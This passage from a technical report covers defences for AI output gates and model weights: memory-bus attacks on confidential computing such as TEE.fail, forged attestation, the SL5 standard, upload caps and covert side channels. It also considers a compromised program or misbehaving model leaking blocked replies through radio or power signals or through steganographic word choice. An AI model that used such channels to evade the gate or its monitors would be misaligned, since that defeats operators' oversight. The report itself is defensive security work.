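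*AMD.* The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM, but they did not get AMD's attestation key. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a separate security processor on the chip signs the attestation reports, with a key that comes from values AMD sets during manufacture. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of Zen 5 processors, stops the host's software from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the bus from doing so. On the first processors with SEV-SNP, other researchers combined several firmware flaws to extract the secret behind the attestation key, which made it possible to forge reports.

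NVIDIA's attestation report proves that a GPU is genuine but isn't tied to a particular CVM, so the researchers didn't have to break into a GPU. They presented a valid report from a GPU in another computer together with a forged Intel report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed the check while running without any protection. Goodin quotes the researchers as saying "we don't even own a GPU to begin with" and lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs with this weakness.

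The researchers also extracted a private key from an SGX program on Secret Network, a blockchain service, without using Intel's certification key. Moving the attestation key somewhere safer would therefore not be enough, because the same attack exposes an application's own keys.

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared about a month earlier. WireTap came from largely the same group as TEE.fail. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and its device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects all DDR4 systems used for confidential computing.

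| Attack | Memory | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Physical; the device only reads | Intel SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Physical; the device redirects memory addresses | Reading and changing memory that SGX protects; also breaks AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the operating system; the device only reads | Keys that certify SGX and TDX reports; an application's keys from an AMD CVM; a passed NVIDIA check without a protected GPU |

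Battering RAM also shows the limits of checking memory only at start-up. After a related attack in 2024, AMD added a start-up test for different addresses that lead to the same memory. The Battering RAM device behaves normally at first and starts redirecting addresses only when the attacker flips a switch, so a start-up test would probably not detect it.

### A machine that only claims to run the gate

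A key service takes a valid report as proof that a genuine processor signed it, and therefore that the software it lists is running. This holds only while nobody else has the signing key. An attacker who steals the key can send valid reports from any computer, even one with another maker's processor. Requiring a fresh report each time doesn't help, because the attacker can sign a new one.

In the worst case for a gate, an attacker decrypts the model's weights and runs the model without the gate. In the two-CVM design described earlier, a key service releases the key to the weights only if both CVMs run approved software, but an attacker with a forged attestation report can get it too. This is far more serious than the loss of one blocked reply, because he can then generate as many replies as he likes. He also needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, so a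 company should protect both even if it trusts its attestation.

The same trick works against a genuine model server that sends its unchecked replies to a gate on another machine. If the server accepts a forged report from a fake gate, it will send that machine every reply, including the ones a real gate would have blocked. A customer who checks a server before sending confidential prompts faces a similar risk.

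The company's physical security offers little protection against this attack, because the attacker can buy a suitable server, tap it at home and use the stolen key over the internet.

### The makers' replies

Intel considers these attacks out of scope. Replying to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. It had published these limits in 2021 and does not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advises customers to find out how well a server is physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control. TEE.fail did not change Intel's position. A spokesman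 told Goodin that fuller protection would add significantly to the cost of owning a server, and that Intel was still looking for a better balance.

AMD announced in its bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. In an email to Goodin, AMD said that SEV-SNP can help against someone who examines memory offline, but not against a tap on a running server. It also pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre.

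NVIDIA told Goodin it knew about the research and would give details after publication. It said physical controls, along with controls like those in Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. But the researchers had forged TDX reports, so this defence depends mostly on the physical controls.

### Guarded buildings and rented servers

The makers' position is reasonable for an operator with its own building. That operator mainly needs protection from hackers who take over the host and from remote administrators, and memory encryption still works against both. A physical attacker would have to bring equipment to the server and also control its operating system. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could get that access and would leave no trace, but the operator can reduce that risk by controlling who enters the room.

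A customer who rents a server from a stranger is in a much worse position. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the host's software. The customer is supposed to trust this company not to touch the memory modules while distrusting everything it does in software. That makes sense if the danger is a hacker inside an otherwise honest cloud company, but the protection is weak against the company itself, which can use a physical tap to do what it can't do through software. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users can't verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement".

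HD Moore, whose research on management controllers appeared earlier, was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". He is right about customers who buy this technology so that they don't have to trust a data centre. The exclusion was public for years, but a buyer could easily miss it. Goodin found that NVIDIA advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic had described such technology as including protections against physical attacks. An operator should therefore rely on the makers' technical documents rather than the advertising.

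Large cloud companies fall between these two cases. Their buildings are well guarded, so a technician would have difficulty tapping a server with equipment carried in a briefcase. But Goodin raises the possibility that a government could order a company to tap its own servers. A customer who fears this would need to own the hardware.

### Encryption that changes with every write

The direct remedy is to add a number v that changes every time the processor writes to a block:

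C = E(K, a, v, P).

If the processor encrypts each block of memory using a number that changes with every write, the same data gives a new ciphertext each time, and an observer can no longer recognise repeats. To detect tampering, the processor also needs to store a check value for each block. It must also check that the data is fresh, because an attacker could put back an old block together with its old number and check value. There are too many numbers to keep inside the chip, so the processor stores them in main memory and protects them with a tree of further check values. Only the top of the tree has to stay inside the chip.

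This takes up memory and time. If a simple design added an 8-byte number and an 8-byte check value to every 64 bytes of data, a server with 1 TB of memory would need another 250 GB to store them. If each step up the tree combines eight entries, the tree has 8 levels for 256 MB of memory and 12 for 1 TB. In the worst case, the processor has to go through every level for a single read, but keeping recently used entries in the chip avoids most of this work.

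Early versions of SGX, for personal computers, used stronger encryption than the server version. They encrypted at most 256 MB of memory according to Goodin, or 512 MB according to Chuang and colleagues, while the server version encrypts up to 1 TB. According to Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel has discontinued the early versions, partly because of their performance. Intel can't add stronger encryption to current processors with an update because the encryption unit is fixed hardware. In September 2026, Sakurai considered waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

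Intel's integrity mode can help the processor detect that a device has redirected or altered data, but it doesn't solve this problem because the TEE.fail device only reads data.

Programmers can imitate the stronger encryption in software. TEE.fail suggests filling half of each 16-byte block with a counter that starts at a random value, so that the block's contents rarely repeat. This doubles the memory needed, which hardly matters for a 4 KB reply, but a 130 MB KV cache would take up 260 MB. The method is most worthwhile for the gate's keys and verdicts, which are small and easy to guess. An operator can't apply it to the program that holds Intel's certification key, because Intel has to sign that program.

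Better encryption would still leave memory addresses visible. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2020) showed that an observer can learn secrets from the pattern of addresses a program uses. Software that converts text into token numbers looks up different entries for different words, so its address pattern may depend on the text. Programmers can prevent this by making the software access memory the same way for any text, but this slows it down.

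### Memory inside the package and sealed cases

A tap is much harder to attach if the memory is in the same package as the processor, as it is in the H100. A TEE.fail device therefore can't read the KV cache or the logits in that GPU's memory.

A processor with memory in its package could hold the gate, its keys and the text of replies in the same way. This memory is usually much smaller than a server's main memory, so the software would have to put the most sensitive data there first. The gate could also keep its most important keys in a separate security chip that never sends them over the memory bus.

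A tamper-detecting case has sensors and a circuit that erases the keys when somebody opens it. The case would have to enclose the memory modules and keep working when the power is off. It would also slow repairs, because opening it to replace a faulty module would erase the keys. It doesn't stop an attacker from tapping his own server and forging reports, so the key service must still be able to identify which processors are in sealed cases.

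### Accepting only known machines

The most practical remedy today is to check which processor a report comes from. Every processor with one of these technologies has a unique identification number, and a key service can refuse any number that isn't on its list. A key stolen from a server outside the list is then useless, because the maker's certificates tie it to that server's number. Secret Network limited itself to a list of known machines after WireTap. A company that owns its servers can easily do the same.

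A customer who rents servers needs somebody to vouch for the machines. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate containing the processor's number. The customer checks the normal attestation report, then compares the processor number in the report with the one in the certificate. In tests of a prototype, this added 5.2 milliseconds on TDX and 5.5 on SGX.

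Sakurai compares this with several other schemes, including these four:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the server | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Its owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud companies | AMD processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a security chip (TPM) or a virtual version of one | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for the TPM's report, and another component to trust |
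| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations with a shared register | Costly physical checks and a majority vote |

Sakurai works for a company that develops confidential computing products, so TEE Anchor's strong showing in this comparison is unsurprising. TEE Anchor is fast because it checks very little. Its certificate proves that an organisation has vouched for the processor, but not where the server is now. If the organisation sells a server and forgets to cancel the certificate, the new owner can tap the server and still pass the check. Proof of Cloud is slower to join, but its members verify the server's location.

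These schemes identify the processor, so they don't solve the problem of the borrowed GPU report, but they should help with it. If the processor's report is genuine, the approved software is running in the CVM and can check the GPU it is connected to. A stronger solution would be for NVIDIA to tie each GPU report to a particular CVM.

A server may also have been tapped before the operator bought it. Sakurai recommends resetting the secrets that an earlier owner could have used to forge reports, and Intel provides a function for this on SGX. After the reset, the operator can trust the list of known processors only to the extent that guards, locks and cameras keep people away from them.

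## Sealing the whole facility: the SL5 standard and limits on covert bandwidth

Each attack described so far needs its own remedy, from a driver setting that clears GPU memory to a list of known processors. An operator who applies all of them is still exposed to unpublished flaws. The alternative is to assume that every machine in a building may leak and to control what crosses the building's boundary, so that a reply that gets past the output gate can't get outside and does little harm.

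This works well for a model's weights, which are so large that a thief would need months or years to send them through a narrow exit, but less well for a blocked reply, which can get through almost any exit in seconds.

### A standard against the most capable attackers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a facility that could plausibly withstand the best-equipped spy agencies. SL5 means Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND, an American research institute, defined in 2024. The draft assumes an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts who work for years, know techniques far ahead of published research and have a budget of up to $1 billion.

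The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, wrote the SL5 standard. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The first version, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is a preliminary draft that no company has to follow. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, states on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at AI companies doesn't reach SL5.

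Less demanding standards are also in preparation. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised crime and insiders, which a company should be able to introduce in 6 to 12 months. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a draft on the security of AI data centres and took comments until 25 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft is voluntary for private companies.

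The SL5 draft counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival could use them to train a copy. But most of its measures are designed to protect the weights.

### Enclaves for the weights

The draft places Weight Enclaves inside a larger area called the SL5 Network. This network has no connection to any external network, and it can span several buildings connected by encrypted lines. The enclaves contain the protected models and every system that reads their weights directly. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

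Only software that staff have tested and signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. If a model designs experiments, its code runs elsewhere in the SL5 Network, in a confined environment with few privileges. This is the same precaution as running an agent's programs on a different machine from the model.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft SL5 standard for a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. The draft forbids an exit to the internet, which a company that sells access to a model would need. The enclave's boundary is still a useful pattern for such a company, because the draft allows requests and answers to cross it.

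The draft also requires AI chips to block the host from their memory without relying on the host's processor, encrypt the links between them, and encrypt data again before the host can export it. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell doesn't meet these requirements, because its memory isolation depends on the processor's own protection. A chip that met them would bring operators closer to a GPU that encrypts its output directly for the gate.

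### The cap on outgoing data

Control SC-7(10) of the draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit has to be low enough that nobody could send out the weights in a useful amount of time, even if no alarm went off. The simplest way to enforce it would be a cable connection that physically can't run faster than the limit.

In 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed capping the total data that a company's model servers may upload. The servers could still answer customers, but even an attacker who controlled all of them couldn't get the weights out. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), Anthropic adopted such limits in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 security measures.

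The SL5 draft leaves the actual number open. Figures from Sarbakysh and Moskvin give an idea of how low it could be. They estimate that a group of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, produces at most about 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU. At two bytes per token, that comes to

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second.

The weights take up 671 GB at one byte each. An attacker who used all the exit bandwidth would need a little over five days to send them, and no customer would get a reply in the meantime. Using only 1% of the bandwidth to avoid notice would take about a year and a half. The cap therefore works best if somebody also checks that customers are getting their replies.

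An operator can lower the cap by sending out less. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its replies before they leave the enclave, or combining many results into one. Removing the reasoning also helps an output gate, because the reasoning may contain details that the final answer leaves out.

Larger transfers have to leave the enclave on encrypted drives. These drives are a second exit, and nobody would notice an extra 4 KB on one of them. An operator with an output gate should either send drives only to another enclave or check their contents at the gate before they leave.

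### One-way links and guards

Government agencies often have to move data between networks with different levels of secrecy. One of their tools is the data diode, a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a light source at one end and only a receiver at the other.

An ordinary network connection carries signals both ways, because the receiving computer confirms the data it gets. If prompts enter the model's network over such a connection, a compromised program there could hide a blocked reply in the timing of its confirmations. A data diode prevents this by letting nothing back along that path.

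A diode doesn't examine the data, so one that points outwards passes both forbidden and permitted replies. Agencies use a cross-domain guard to inspect data at the border between two networks and release only what the rules allow. An output gate is a guard for a model's replies. The SL5 draft builds on NIST's security catalogue, which warns that high-assurance guards are generally not available as ordinary commercial products.

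A guard is useless if data can go around it. Open Security Architecture's *SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement* reproduces NIST's guidance that organisations should avoid creating any logical path between the two sides that bypasses the guard. Physical separation may also have to be strong enough to rule out covert channels. Together with Anderson's condition that the system must always invoke the check, this guidance applies complete mediation to a whole network.

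An operator could combine the two tools by sending prompts in through one diode and replies out to the gate through another. A compromised serving program could then send network traffic only to the gate. The server's management network would need the same treatment.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes complete facilities with diodes, strict separation between their parts, and formally verified protocols, which are mathematically proved to meet their specification. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology. But they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software could be awkward for an output gate because its classifier needs updates when people find new ways to trick it.

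The SL5 draft doesn't include an output gate, but it adopts a NIST control for data that moves between security domains. That control covers both malicious code and information unsuitable for release. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to hostile material in incoming data, such as poisoned training examples, but an operator could also use it for outgoing replies.

### Checking the cable with network taps

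A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Researchers want to use taps to verify future international agreements on AI, for instance to show that a data centre isn't secretly training a new model. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and that taps on the much faster links inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%.

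A passive tap splits off some of the light in a fibre. An operator could use one to check the gate by comparing everything that leaves the building with the gate's record of approved output. Anything without a matching approval would set off an alarm, though the tap couldn't stop it from leaving.

An active tap receives traffic and sends it on, so it can also change or block it. A program can hide data in the timing of packets or in unused header fields, and an active tap that removes such signals is called an active warden. According to nacicankaya, wardens should be less disruptive on outside connections than on the links between GPUs.

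Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a simpler method, which measures only how much data moves between servers. In one of their tests on two servers, training a model produced about 1 GB of traffic per second, while answering requests averaged about 10 KB per second. Training is therefore easy to distinguish from answering requests, but a leaked 4 KB reply is hard to detect because it adds only 13 bytes per second to the five-minute averages they used.

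All these methods have the same requirement, that no data leaves by a path without a tap.

### Physical channels around the cable

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys how a data centre could send out data that bypasses its taps. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The survey came out of a three-week research sprint and takes its measurements from other researchers' experiments. It assumes that a state owns the data centre and may have put hidden transmitters in the servers, while inspectors from another party try to catch it.

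The last column of the table shows how long each channel would need for a 4 KB reply, or 32,000 bits.

| Channel | Example | Bits per second | Time for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | Ordinary memory modules as transmitters, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Hidden optical fibre | Fibre that picks up vibrations | millions (estimate) | well under 0.1 seconds |
| Sound in air | Ultrasonic transmitter at 6 metres | 180,000 | 0.2 seconds |
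| Sound in solids | Through 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 million | 0.002 seconds |
| Sound in cooling water | Through layers of steel, water and steel | 4 million | 0.008 seconds |
| Power lines | Software that varies the processor's power use | 1,000 | 32 seconds |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | High-impedance receiver | hundreds of thousands (estimate) | under 0.4 seconds |
| Physical access | A smuggled flash drive | depends on the person | depends on the person |

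Most of these channels require special hardware. In the steel experiments, for example, researchers attached the transmitters to clean, flat surfaces with a coupling gel, which nobody could do on a guarded server without leaving traces.

The radio and power-line examples are more worrying for an output gate because a program can create these signals with the server's normal parts. A model that runs its own code, or a compromised serving program, could send them, but would still need an accomplice with a receiver nearby. The memory signal reached about 3 metres from a computer in a metal case and more than 8 metres from one with a glass panel.

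MIRI leaves out magnetic and thermal channels because they are too slow to matter for its purpose, but they are fast enough to carry a reply. In one experiment that MIRI cites, researchers varied a processor's workload to send 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) to a receiver 1.5 metres away. A 4 KB reply takes about 13 minutes at that speed.

### How noise limits a channel

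The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data without errors through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the strength of the signal at the receiver, and N is the strength of the noise. A wider band allows more pulses per second, and a stronger signal lets the receiver distinguish more levels in each pulse. Real devices always transmit at rates below C.

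Engineers give the ratio S/N in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. At 0 dB the signal and the noise are equally strong, and at −20 dB the noise is 100 times stronger.

MIRI calculates what it would take to hold a band of 1 GHz, wide enough for very fast radio signals, to 1,000 bits per second:

1,000 = 1,000,000,000 × log₂(1 + S/N)

log₂(1 + S/N) = 0.000001

S/N = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.00000069, or about −62 dB.

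The noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal. A defender can achieve this by weakening the signal, adding noise, or both.

At 1,000 bits per second, 70 GB of weights would take almost 18 years to leave, but the reply would take only 32 seconds. Stretching the reply to a year would mean cutting the rate to about 0.001 bits per second. For signals this weak, the rate is proportional to S/N, so cutting it by a factor of a million means lowering S/N by another 60 dB, or about 122 dB in total. The defender would also have to do this for every other channel.

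### Shields, jammers and inspections

The SL5 draft relies mainly on shielding. Rooms that can hold protected data have no wireless devices and no windows, except sealed ones where safety rules require them. The rooms also follow TEMPEST, a set of US government rules for preventing spies from reading a machine's radio emissions or power use. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of such a room run through hardened, alarmed pipes, even if the traffic is encrypted.

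Racks in a Weight Enclave also need their own shielded enclosures, which weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that advanced models might deliberately use a machine's radio emissions to communicate. They leave open whether every rack needs the full 100 dB.

MIRI's design is cheaper and easier to add to an existing data centre. It combines four layers:

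1. Inspectors look for hardware that has no business in a server, such as antennas or ultrasonic transmitters.
2. Metal enclosures and filters weaken the signals that remain.
3. Jammers fill the relevant frequencies with noise that the attacker can't predict.
4. Sensors listen for signals that shouldn't be there.

Jamming would normally blind the defender's own sensors too. MIRI proposes two solutions from electronic warfare. The defender can switch the jammer off very briefly at random times and listen, or can subtract the jamming from what the sensors receive, since the defender knows exactly what the jammer is sending. Researchers have removed 39 dB of their own jamming by subtraction, using ordinary radio equipment.

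Thin metal is enough for the walls, since one millimetre of steel blocks radio waves at 800 MHz almost completely. Any leak will therefore come from doors, cable openings and air vents. MIRI recommends running cables, air and water through channels with at least two right-angled bends.

Power cables are harder to secure. Commercial filters remove fast signals but let slow ones through along with the electricity. MIRI calculates that if a hidden signal is as strong as the noise, a single filtered cable can still carry 10,000 bits per second, and a group of eight racks has 64 cables. Jamming with noise subtraction should reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. All 64 together could still carry roughly 1,000 bits per second, enough to send the reply in about half a minute.

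The design deals with sound by leaving air gaps between racks and standing them on vibration-damping mounts. Cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and electrical signals. The inspectors' own equipment can convert the light in optical fibres into an electrical signal and back, so no light from the servers leaves the enclosure.

MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the $32 million or so that the racks themselves cost. The estimate excludes guards and the hardware that inspectors destroy, and MIRI had trouble pricing the power filters because manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand. Even at several times this price, the parts would be cheap compared with the servers. But as MIRI itself suggests, engineers should build the design and try to get past it before anyone relies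 on it.

Inspectors can't take apart every server, so they have to choose a sample. If a share p of the racks is rigged, and a thorough inspection always finds the hidden device, the chance of finding at least one rigged rack among n is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Inspectors who examine ten racks have a 65% chance of finding a rigged one if 10% of the racks are rigged, but less than a 10% chance if only 1% are. Those odds are acceptable for an agreement on AI training, since secret training requires many machines, but a thief who wants one reply needs only one rigged rack. If the inspectors destroy the racks they examine, ten inspections cost $40 million.

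The SL5 draft calls for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical parts before first use and periodically afterwards. X-rays don't destroy the parts, so an operator can X-ray a much larger sample than it could test destructively.

### Why a cap doesn't stop a short reply

MIRI accepts a few thousand bits per second of hidden traffic because stopping all of it would cost far more. The table shows how long different secrets would take to leak at three rates, using the sizes from earlier sections. The first rate is the magnetic channel's, the second is within MIRI's target, and the third is the rate of the radio signal through concrete.

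| What the thief sends | Size | At 40 bits per second | At 5,000 bits per second | At 100,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a 1,000-token reply | 4 KB | 13 minutes | 6.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Last-layer hidden states | 8 MB | 19 days | 3.6 hours | 11 minutes |
| KV cache of the reply | 130 MB | 10 months | 2.4 days | 2.9 hours |
| Log of a million replies | 4 GB | 25 years | 74 days | 3.7 days |
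| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 70 GB | 440 years | 3.5 years | 65 days |

A cap of 5,000 bits per second protects the weights well and a large log fairly well. It also forces a thief to convert hidden states or a KV cache back to text before sending them, but a compromised serving program already has the text.

Adjusting the cap would not solve this for a model that writes to customers, because a forbidden reply is no larger than a permitted one. Any cap high enough to let permitted replies out would also let forbidden ones out. The 72 GPUs in the DeepSeek example could produce about 720 replies of 1,000 tokens every second, so one extra reply would not be noticeable.

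Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their control relies on the protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and they call for other controls where this isn't true.

By the same reasoning, a cap can protect a short text only if the permitted output is much shorter still. If a model only sorts emails into 16 categories, the enclave needs to release just 4 bits per email, and a compromised program would have to misuse the category labels of 8,000 emails to send out one 4 KB text. This is strong protection for such narrow tasks but no use for a chatbot.

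RAND researchers describe a similar problem with algorithmic insights, the ideas that let a company train better models with the same hardware. Unlike weights, these insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

MIRI's favourable conclusion also depends on the adversary being what it calls covert, meaning that he cheats only if he is unlikely to get caught. A state that has signed an agreement might behave this way, because it would have to hide its secret training for months and a single discovery could end the agreement. But somebody who steals a dangerous reply needs only a few seconds, so the text is already out if the operator discovers the theft an hour later.

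Fear of discovery should still deter employees, who could lose their jobs or go to prison. It will have much less effect on a foreign agency that planted a device years ago, and it is unclear whether it would affect a misbehaving model at all.

### Protecting a short reply

The most important measure is still checking the content at the only exit, as in the design with two CVMs. At the enclave's boundary, the gate should take only the text from the model's side and build new network packets around it, which discards anything hidden in the old headers. Releasing replies at fixed intervals also removes most of what a program could signal through timing.

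A model could still hide a forbidden text in the wording of harmless replies, for example by choosing between two synonyms. If it hid one bit in each token, 32 replies of 1,000 tokens could carry the whole 4 KB, and the classifier would approve each one. Having a second, trusted model reword every reply would probably disrupt such a code, but customers might notice the loss in quality. The SL5 draft lists monitoring for hidden messages among its additional measures but doesn't explain how to do it for text.

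Shielding has to cover signals that don't travel through the cable. The operator should start with radio emissions and power lines, because an attacker can use them without hidden hardware. MIRI would also secure these first if time were short. If nobody can place a receiver within 10 metres of the racks, most of the channels that software alone can create also become much harder to use.

Detection is more useful if it triggers an automatic response. Suppose a sensor detects an unexplained signal and the server stops one second later. At 5,000 bits per second, 625 bytes, or about 100 words, leave in that second. Those words could be the crucial part of an answer, but the shutdown prevents the rest of the reply and any later replies from leaving.

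Shields and sensors can't stop a person from reading a reply on a screen and copying it by hand. A 1,000-token reply is about 750 words, which fits on two sheets of paper. The SL5 draft therefore requires at least two cleared people in any protected room, one of whom must escort everyone without the highest clearance. The two-person key suggested earlier for blocked replies serves the same purpose.
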